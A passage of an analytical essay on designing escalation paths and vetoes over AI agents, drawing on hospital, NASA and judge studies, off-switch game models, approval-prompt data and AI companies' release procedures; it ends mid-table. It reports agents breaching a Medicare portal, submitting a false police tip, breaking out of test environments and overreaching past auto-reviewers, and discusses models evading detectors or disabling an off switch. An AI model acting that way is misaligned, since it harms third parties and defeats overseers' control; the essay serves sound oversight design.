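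Hospitals that prepared longer or made calls compulsory used their teams far more. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients at a hospital that prepared for a year, compared with 8.7 per 1,000 admissions in MERIT. It found lower long-term mortality after the hospital introduced its team, but it covers only surgical patients at that hospital. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* reports 88.2 calls per 1,000 admissions at a Californian hospital that required a call when a patient showed at least two of eight warning signs.

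Staff still ignore many triggers. *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts* counted how often patients' readings crossed a threshold and whether anyone called. Staff may modify a threshold for a particular patient, such as one whose blood pressure is always low, so the last column leaves those cases out.

| Who should respond | Triggers | Threshold modified | Calls | No call, as a share of the rest |
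|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency team | 285 | 120 | 99 | 40% |
| Wider clinical team | 825 | 314 | 180 | 65% |
| Nurse | 2,330 | 624 | 383 | 78% |

Staff ignored the mildest triggers most often, and these were also the most common. Staff were probably right to skip some of the calls, but a rule that people break three times out of four is no longer much help in deciding when a call matters. The hospital should therefore keep its list of compulsory flags short.

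Other studies give lower or higher figures depending on whom they count. Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues (2016), in *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team*, found that 22% of 285 calls at a Portuguese hospital were not made in time. Their sample includes only patients for whom someone eventually called, so the share among all patients who needed help could be higher. In an Australian study covered by *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, 157 of 200 patients had met milder criteria for an urgent review in the day before someone called the emergency team. The researchers found no documented nursing action after 91 of the first warnings, though staff may have acted without recording it.

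Fixed triggers have two advantages. The judge does not have to decide whether a case is serious enough, and a nurse or pharmacist who follows a rule needs no other justification for contacting someone senior. Discretion covers dangers that the rule's writers did not foresee. *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*, a 2025 study of 4,634 calls, found that 34% were based on abnormal vital signs alone, 27% on a nurse's worry alone and 39% on both. A rule based only on vital signs might have missed more than a quarter of the calls, and one based only on worry might have missed about a third. The Californian study also suggests that vital signs may be worse than other bedside observations at identifying patients who need help.

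The pharmacist should have both options. The software could flag every opioid limit that rises by more than half, whether or not she has noticed it, and she could flag anything else that worries her.

### Getting past a superior

A trigger does not help if the judge is afraid to use it. In a 1966 study by Hofling and colleagues, a doctor they did not know telephoned 22 nurses and ordered twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. Twenty-one were about to give it when an observer stepped in. In 1977 Rank and Jacobson tried a similar experiment with an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to comply. The studies differed in several ways, including the decade, so they don't show how much talking to colleagues mattered. They do suggest that nurses' willingness to question an order can depend on the setting.

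People can also practise objecting. Medicine borrowed the *two-challenge rule* from aviation: a junior who sees a danger objects twice and, if the senior person still gives no adequate answer, takes action or goes to someone else. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught the rule to anaesthesia trainees in simulated operations and found that the trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively afterwards. The study compared trainees with their own earlier performance, so some of the gain may have come from practice in the simulator. It also can't show whether trainees would challenge a real consultant who writes their references.

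Some industries go further and give every worker *stop-work authority*, a formal right to halt a job that looks unsafe. Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had this right in April 2010, but nobody used it after a pressure test gave abnormal readings, and the blowout that followed killed 11 people. The crew had accepted a harmless explanation for the readings, so the failure was partly one of judgement. Research on stop-work authority is largely qualitative and reveals little about how often workers use it. Weber and colleagues (2018) examined what helps and hinders people in stopping work, in a paper whose title begins with the remark "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done".

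A second channel lets the judge take a flag past the person who overruled it. Suppose the pharmacist appeals half of the true flags that the manager overrules, and the medical director agrees with her 70% of the time. Then *a* rises from 0.70 to 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 0.81, and the hospital stops between one and two more dangerous changes a year. If she appeals only when she is sure, few false flags will reach the director. The director has to look at the evidence independently, though. Columbia's engineers gained nothing when managers decided on the request for images by consulting one another.

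Rodney Rocha had someone to write to at NASA but did not send the email, so people who use the channel also need protection. The manager should have no say in the pharmacist's appraisal or pay. The hospital may retrain her if her false-alarm rate climbs, but it shouldn't penalise a single false alarm. A drill can test whether the protection works. If she flags 80% of the planted dangers when the change appears to come from a ward nurse but only 50% when it appears to come from the head of surgery, she does not feel safe.

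### Holds, deadlines and silence

A *temporary hold* lets the judge pause an action until the veto holder can respond to her flag. Otherwise, the flag could arrive too late to be useful. The hold lasts for a set time, say four hours, and the veto holder can lift it sooner. It requires less trust in the judge than a full veto would, because the veto holder still makes the decision.

In the hospital, a hold might only raise q, the share of flags that arrive in time, from 0.90 to 0.95, and the escalation path would then stop 53% of dangerous changes instead of 50%. A hold helps far more when the AI agent acts quickly. If changes went live within a minute and only a tenth of the flags arrived in time, the path would stop less than 6% of dangerous changes without a hold.

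Agents often act too fast for a person to place the hold, so AI companies have begun to let software do it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had to modify the version it uses in training because a model might learn there to evade a detector that keeps interrupting it.

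Every hold needs a deadline, and the organization has to decide what happens if nobody answers by then. Of the pharmacist's 66 flags in a year, 16 are true and 50 are false. Stopping flagged changes by default is better for the hospital if a dangerous change does more than about three times as much harm as a needless delay (50/16), which is almost certainly true of opioid limits. Only 4 of the 954 changes she does not flag are dangerous, so stopping those by default would be worthwhile only if the harm were nearly 240 times as great. If nobody answers by the deadline, a flagged change should therefore be stopped and an unflagged one should proceed.

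If an unanswered flag lapses and the change goes ahead, a manager who wants the change can get it by not replying. If the flag blocks the change until he replies, he has a reason to answer, but his absence can hold up useful work for days. Stopping an agent halfway through an update can also be unsafe, because it could leave some pumps with the new library and others with the old one. The hospital should therefore define in advance a safe state to return to.

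The person who receives a flag may not respond. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of a rapid response system* reports that at a Nigerian teaching hospital, no team member came to 11 of 95 emergency calls, and the full team of four never came to any. Those who missed calls said they were busy with other clinical work. If the manager hasn't responded by the deadline, the flag should go automatically to a named deputy who has time set aside for it.

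### Overruling in writing

Requiring a written reason for overruling a flag can discourage people from doing it, just as paperwork can discourage refusals. The requirement tends to raise both a and b, because refusing becomes the easier option, so it suits actions for which a missed harm is much worse than a false block.

Anthropic found a related weakness in how it reviews its training environments, the tasks on which it trains its models. Automated monitors flagged faulty environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Such criteria also make dismissals easier to audit, because a second reviewer can check the stated reason.

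Exceptions can weaken a rule even if everyone follows the procedure. In the hospital chart study, staff had modified the threshold in 42% of the cases that would otherwise have required a call to the emergency team. Many of these changes were surely right, but whoever can grant exceptions partly controls the veto. Before the Challenger accident, Larry Mulloy could waive the launch constraint on the booster seals even though he also managed the boosters.

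The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* proposed to take this power away from the programme. NASA would create an independent Technical Engineering Authority, which alone could grant waivers from the shuttle's technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, run the hazard reporting systems and verify that each launch was ready. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Managers would have to justify any exception to these engineers, instead of engineers having to persuade managers not to launch, as in 1986.

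NASA set up the authority under its chief engineer and reorganized it in 2006, spreading the work across its field centres and adding separate authorities for safety and for health. The programmes these authorities check do not fund them. But the authorities' decisions aren't final, because a dispute with a programme manager can go up the hierarchy as far as the administrator, who runs the agency.

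The arrangement was soon tested. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off its fuel tank again. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. They put their objections in writing but did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and landed safely, which does not prove that Griffin was right. But unlike the officials who launched Challenger, he had heard clear objections directly from the people who held them and had accepted the risk on the record.

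The hospital could copy this on a small scale. The manager could overrule the pharmacist only by sending the medical director a written reason, and only the chief pharmacist could grant an exception to a dose ceiling.

### Two late warnings in 2026

Escalation can also run between organizations. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI could find out what its agent had done, but only Services Australia, which runs the portal, could repair it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages released to parliament.

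| Step | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team documented it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia | To 10 September | At least 29 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | To 19 September | 9 |

The longest delay came before anyone at OpenAI had flagged the breach. The company found it while reviewing billions of past training and test runs, so a faster channel to the Australian government would not have helped until August. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff, a claim it could test by staging a similar break-in.

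A deadline for notification would have helped in the four weeks that followed. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) quotes his conclusion that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". A company could promise a short first notice within, say, three days and a full account later. Some first notices will be false alarms, but checking one is a far smaller problem for an agency than leaving a vulnerability open for a month.

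OpenAI then sent its warning to an address for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They began to validate the warning after the weekend and confirmed the vulnerability on the fifth day. Nothing happened while the warning went unacknowledged. OpenAI could have adopted a rule to telephone a named official if it had no acknowledgement within a few hours. Kwon agreed that the breach might not have come to light without the email.

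Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI did not consider an incident at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare serious enough to meet its fixed trigger for disclosure, because it seemed consistent with public access. Information Age reports that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to Medicare. A trigger based only on what an agent obtained will miss failed attempts, which can warn an organization of what may come next.

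In the other case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. CBS News (2026), in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, dates that notice to 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The delay did little damage, but only because the submission happened to be marked as spam and never reached the police. A hold on any form addressed to a police force would have stopped the tip before it was sent, though it would also have paused some harmless tasks.

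Anthropic was much quicker with the security-test incidents. It began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, identified three incidents the next day and notified the affected organizations on 27 July. Like a temporary hold, the pause did not require the company to know exactly what had happened. But the review came late, since the fourth incident, which it missed, dated from January.

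Australia's government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and both companies told the inquiry that they would welcome it. A deadline that runs from the day a company discovers an incident could have removed most of the 29 days that followed discovery in the Medicare case, but none of the 54 days before it. To shorten that earlier period, a law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents closely enough to notice incidents sooner.

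## When the people who can block cannot judge

An escalation path works only if a judge notices the danger and flags it. If nobody does, the IT change manager has only his own judgement, and he caught 30% of the harmful changes in the planted-case test. A simple model of a machine with an off switch shows how much a veto is worth when the person holding it often misses harmful changes.

### What a veto is worth

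*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that is considering an action and a human who can switch it off. The machine can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait for an answer, or switch itself off for a payoff of 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, and the machine cannot tell which. Acting at once yields 7 − 3 = 4 on average. If the machine instead waits for a human who is right with probability r, whether the action is good or bad, she approves a good action with probability r and a bad one with probability 1 − r. A blocked action is worth 0, so the average is 7r − 3(1 − r) = 10r − 3. Waiting is better than acting at once only if r is above 0.7. A perfect judge raises the average from 4 to 7, while someone who flips a coin lowers it to 2.

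The threshold is 0.7 because a person who approves everything is right 70% of the time. Approving everything therefore adds nothing, and refusing actions without good grounds is worse. The average is 4 + 3s − 7f, where s is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

| Veto holder | s | f | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Refuses a tenth at random | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.60 |
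| IT change manager, at his tested rates | 0.30 | 0.025 | 4.73 |
| Pharmacist, at her tested rates | 0.80 | 0.05 | 6.05 |
| Perfect judge | 1 | 0 | 7.00 |

Higher stakes require a better judge. If the bad outcome is a loss of 100 instead of 10, acting at once loses 23 on average. Waiting for the human yields 37r − 30 on average, which is above 0 only if r exceeds 0.81. Otherwise, the machine should switch itself off.

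All this assumes a machine whose only aim is to do what is best for the human, and which is unsure what that is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a machine never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational human's approval, because she refuses only when refusal is better for her. Waiting can be worse when the human is not rational. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let its passenger switch it off. A machine that is certain of its objective also has a reason to disable the switch, unless the human always chooses what that objective recommends. The model therefore shows when a well-meaning machine should accept a veto, but it does not show that a real AI agent would.

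The machine's confidence matters too. In the example, the threshold for r always equals the machine's estimate of the chance that its action is good. A machine that puts this chance at 0.95 when it is really 0.7 would wait only for a human who is right more than 95% of the time, and bypass many people who could have corrected it. Whoever designs the oversight should therefore estimate these numbers independently of the machine. Too little confidence is also a problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a very uncertain machine asks so often that it is of little use.

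In the original game, the human knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the human and the machine each some information the other lacks. In one example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code it has obtained suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

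| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to approve only when she has version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, because old code does little damage on the wrong computer and the user knows that any request concerns new code. So even when the user is rational and the machine shares her aims, the best arrangement can leave some actions outside her veto.

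Garber and colleagues show that a party that knows everything the other knows can decide alone without any loss. The machine can also always defer without loss if it can pass on everything it has observed. Between these extremes, giving the human better information can reduce how often the machine should ask. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the user sees only the first digit of her version number. When she sees the whole number, it does better to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. More information never lowers the payoff if the human understands what a request implies, but it can lower the payoff if she ignores what the request implies. A manager who reviews an agent's proposals should therefore know which kinds of change the agent makes without asking him.

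### When a person should overrule an AI

Even an expert's veto can do harm if the AI is the better judge. Suppose a radiologist and an AI both decide whether a brain scan shows a bleed. The AI is right 90% of the time and she is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 scans, only the AI is right on 180 and only she is right on 80. They disagree on these 260, and the AI is right on about 69% of them. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, 80% of the final answers are correct, compared with 90% if she never does.

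In practice, errors are rarely independent, because a blurred scan is hard for both the person and the AI. If they are both wrong on 50 scans instead of 20, the AI is right in 150 of the 200 disagreements, or 75%, so the case for overruling it is even weaker.

To justify an override, she needs to know something about this scan that makes an AI error more likely. The odds start at 180 to 80 against her, so any clue must be more than 2.25 times as common when the AI is wrong as when it is right. She might know, for example, that the patient moved and that the AI tends to misread the resulting streaks. Suppose such streaks appear in 60% of the disagreements in which the AI is wrong and in 10% of those in which it is right. If she overrules the AI only on those scans, she corrects 48 errors and introduces 18, and 93% of the final answers are correct, more than either would get right alone.

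An override can also be justified when the AI is probably right, if wrongly deferring to it would do enough harm. When she sees a bleed and the AI does not, the chance that she is right is about 31%, assuming that bleeds are as common as clear scans and that she and the AI are each as likely to miss a bleed as to see one in a clear scan. She should still order a follow-up scan if missing a bleed is more than 2.25 times as bad as a needless scan. A veto therefore requires less accuracy when it leads to a minor precaution than when it leads to a burdensome step.

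Few people seem to choose their overrides well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who decide on bail with the help of an algorithm. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, suggests that good overriders may be better at picking out what matters from information the algorithm lacks. The evidence comes from only 62 judges, but if the pattern holds elsewhere, an organization should give the right to overrule only to people with a record of using it well, and seniority alone is not enough to identify them.

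### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that measured it in 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the study measures trust in supposed AI advice, not the effect of a real product. Still, it suggests that teaching the IT change manager pharmacology would solve only part of his problem if he always sees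 the agent's number first.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. People corrected fewer of the wrong labels when corrections took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

Other studies find the opposite error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice from an AI more often than they followed wrong advice, and neither group followed wrong advice more than 9% of the time. The experiment did not test whether people overlook a danger because the AI fails to mention it, which is the main risk when a manager reads an agent's description of its own changes.

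*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) shows how much good advice people can waste when they have the final say. It evaluated a pilot in a city department that inspects restaurants. Inspectors normally chose where to go. For four two-week periods, the department gave them lists that mixed three kinds of restaurant in random order: those the inspectors had ranked as most likely to have violations, those with the most past violations, and those picked by a more complex model that also used Yelp reviews.

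Both algorithms chose restaurants with over 50% more violations than the ones inspectors chose, and the simple average of past violations did nearly as well as the complex model. But inspectors were only half as likely to visit a restaurant an algorithm recommended as one they had ranked highly themselves, which eliminated much of the gain.

The researchers found little sign that the overrides served goals that the algorithms did not include, such as shortening journeys, catching overdue inspections, or directing visits to more serious violations or more popular restaurants. Dislike of algorithms is also an unlikely explanation, since the department had not told inspectors where the recommendations came from. The inspectors seem to have trusted their own rules of thumb about which restaurants are dirty. The published version of *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Kim and colleagues,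 2024) adds interviews with 55 departments, all of which gave inspectors considerable authority. The pilot covered one department and a task in which past records are good predictors, so an algorithm may have a smaller advantage elsewhere.

Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad can trust AI too much or too little, and which mistake they make may well depend on which option is easier. The people checking labels could accept a suggestion without extra work, while the inspectors could follow a plan they already had in mind. These results therefore don't show that people generally make one mistake or the other.

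### Approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve each command or file change, which gave them a veto over nearly every step. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

Many users stopped using the veto. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had run 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some of them had moved from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it. By June 2026, about half of active users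 of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

A 97% approval rate, like the hospital's override rate, can't show whether people are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment much like the hospital's planted-case test. The vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

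Anthropic then gave the same commands to *auto mode*, in which a classifier, a second AI model, approves or blocks each action instead of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of them.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and auto mode had both held a veto, they would have stopped 943 of the commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. The human veto would have added about half a percentage point and required dozens of interruptions per session. Real users may do somewhat better, since the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing at stake. Anthropic also benefits commercially from fewer interruptions. But neither point is likely to reverse the result, because the gap is so large.

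In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Its classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check reviews whatever the first one stops. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the second check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through from about 7% to 17%. The 17% figure is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

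OpenAI made a similar change to Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical breakdown of 10,000 actions inside the company. 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where they needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. A separate agent reviewed them instead and refused seven. Codex found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

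OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99% of what it reviews, an even higher rate than that of Claude Code's users, but it rejected about 90% of the test cases in which an agent overreached.

Both companies have in effect moved the veto from people who judged poorly to automated reviewers that judge better, but these reviewers have weaknesses too. OpenAI's testers misled the company's reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that it offers no protection against a model that hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Fewer prompts might help them concentrate, but even early in a session the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands. People who review such changes therefore need to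 understand the commands as well as have time to read them.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them for a whole task, but only 3% of single commands. This is probably because a plan concerns what the user wants, which the user can judge best, while a command concerns what a computer will do, which many users can't easily tell. The hospital manager might be just as good at judging whether an update should run during a busy shift, even though he cannot judge the doses in it.

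The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The experiment with coding prompts supports this. The testers' detection rate fell by more than two thirds within a session, and a warning at the start would not have reduced the number of prompts they had to read.

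### Blame without control

If the tenfold opioid limit kills a patient, the hospital's log will show that the IT change manager approved it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organization behind it. One of Elish's cases is the accident at Three Mile Island. A light on the control panel suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, and much of the blame fell on the operators who had relied on the light.

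An organization may even find this convenient, because a named approver satisfies auditors and gives investigators someone to question, whether or not that person could have recognised the danger. Testing the approver with planted cases would expose the problem before anything goes wrong.

People with little real choice also feel less responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch videos of a delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations. After each video, participants had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one, depending on the group. In the last round, every option led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

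Participants with a single option, much like the IT change manager, could only accept the AI's choice or refuse it. They made the best decisions, because the AI was always right until the last round, but they felt less responsible for the crash than the other groups did, and felt that they knew less and had less influence on the outcome. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. Across all groups, participants rejected every option in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing so could not save the drone.

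The participants with one option did not hold the drone's developer any more responsible than the others did. If an organization appoints an approver so that someone is responsible, the approver may therefore not feel responsible, and may not hold the developer any more responsible either. The participants were amateurs in a simulation, though, and a person can be responsible without feeling responsible.

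The study also found that accuracy improved only in the group with one option, which had no meaningful decision to make. This complicates the usual advice to give overseers more choice. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human at all when an AI is reliable enough that giving the overseer only one option is safest. A hospital in that situation could drop the approval step and hold whoever maintains the agent responsible for its errors.

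### Skills that fade

An approver who rarely has to judge may also become worse at it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators in practice, but leaves them to step in when something unusual happens, which is when they need their skills most.

Warnings that AI use weakens clinical skill are more common than measurements of the effect. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, for example, collects concerns that trainees who use AI as an answer engine may get less practice in working out a diagnosis, but most of these concerns come from opinion papers and surveys. Budzyń and colleagues provided some direct evidence in 2025, from colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in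 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the centres introduced an AI tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop. The doctors were also still doing the examinations themselves, and someone who only approves an AI's proposals gets even less practice.

The IT change manager would catch about six dangerous changes a year at his tested rates, and he would seldom learn about the ones he missed unless they caused an accident. That is too little feedback for him to improve, or even to notice if he got worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes training overseers on cases known to be wrong. If the hospital planted four such cases a month and told him the results afterwards, he would see 48 more dangerous changes a year. It could also have him set a few dose limits himself before seeing the agent's proposals,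 so that he would practise forming judgements as well as checking them.

### The case for a veto holder who is not an expert

There are good reasons to give the veto, or at least a share of it, to someone without expertise, even though all of this suggests giving it to whoever judges best.

Legitimacy is one reason to give the veto to someone other than the best judge. A lower opioid limit prevents some overdoses but leaves some patients in pain for longer. The pharmacist can estimate both effects, but her training does not settle how much pain is acceptable to prevent one overdose. Someone who answers to patients or the public has a stronger claim to make that decision. In the off-switch game, r is the chance of being right about a fixed payoff, so the game doesn't capture this disagreement over what the payoff should be.

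Another is independence, since experts often have a stake in what they judge. The engineers who built the hospital's agent know it best, but they have reasons to want it to succeed, and a whole profession can share an interest in using a technology or in keeping it out. An outside veto holder has less to gain from the decision.

A non-expert can also demand reasons. Suppose the manager refuses every change until a pharmacist who did not work on the agent has approved it and given her reasons in writing. He would then block the 80% of dangerous changes that she flags. Most of the benefit comes from her judgement, but writing an explanation may lead her to check again, and he may notice if she has not answered his question. By demanding reasons from whoever wants the action to go ahead, he also avoids the reversed burden of proof that the Challenger engineers faced. But he should be wary of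 the AI agent's own reasons, since a fluent explanation can persuade someone who cannot check it.

A non-expert may also abuse or neglect a veto. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) assumes that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. He draws his remedy from democratic theory, which holds that citizens can trust a government partly because institutions such as regular elections are built on distrust. He proposes six principles for overseers: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

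At the hospital, the manager might have to give reasons for approvals as well as refusals. He could hold the veto for a year at a time, and keep it only if he passes another planted-case test. The veto could cover software changes but not decisions about treatment. Staff and patients could appeal his decisions to someone with the power to reverse them, and the hospital would publish how often he was right. Laux derives these principles of institutional design from political theory rather than trials, so we don't yet know how much each would improve oversight.

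Adding people who cannot judge may make a collective decision worse. Suppose the hospital appoints three IT managers who make independent errors, and each refuses 30% of dangerous changes and 2.5% of harmless ones, the rates found in testing. If blocking a change takes two refusals, the panel stops only 22% of dangerous changes, fewer than one manager would alone. If any one of them can block a change, the panel stops 66% of dangerous changes and 7% of harmless ones. The 66% figure assumes independent errors, but people with the same gap in their knowledge tend to miss the same dangers. One manager and one pharmacist, each with a veto, would stop 86% of dangerous changes and still only 7% of harmless ones.

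## Who can stop the release of an AI model

Decisions to release an AI model are rare and slow, which should make them easier to get right than decisions on forty dose limits. But nobody can test the people in charge the way the hospital tested its IT change manager, because a company can't mix 40 dangerous models in with 160 safe ones and count how many its chief executive refuses. To find out whether the people who can judge a model have any say in its release, outsiders have to read the companies' written procedures and look at what happened when people disagreed.

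### Release procedures at three companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The July 2026 version was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic (2026). Staff experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and outside experts usually comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the draft and comments and decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up, separate from its shareholders, to protect its public mission.

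The board and the Trust have a veto in one situation. Both must approve a Risk Report if a major reason for proceeding is that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway, an argument Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. But the officer, one of the two people whose decision might need approval, also interprets the policy and so helps determine whether approval is required. The rule also covers only Risk Reports, which appear every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model in between, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not require the board or the Trust to approve that analysis.

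Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped this commitment because it feared that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that the company can now signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptably high and still proceed. The decision now depends on the judgement of named people instead of a fixed rule, so it matters more who they are.

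Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's top leadership approves or rejects the recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, but someone still has to judge whether the reduction is sufficient.

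The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the four members of OpenAI's board committee could halt a release they considered unsafe. This power was part of the agreements under which the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the company restructure. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, so the arrangement comes close to joining the power to judge with the power to block. He declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the agreements, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission in safety decisions, not shareholders' financial interests. That removes one bad incentive, but the committee still depends on the company for most of what it knows about a model.

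Google publishes less about who can stop a release. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines capability levels at which a model needs extra protection. According to Google (2026), a forum called Launch Review approves model releases, while a council of senior managers and Alphabet directors deals with advanced AI more broadly. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, finds the framework's new governance section thin and its external accountability limited.

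| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the dangers | Staff experts | Senior staff in several teams | Its own staff |
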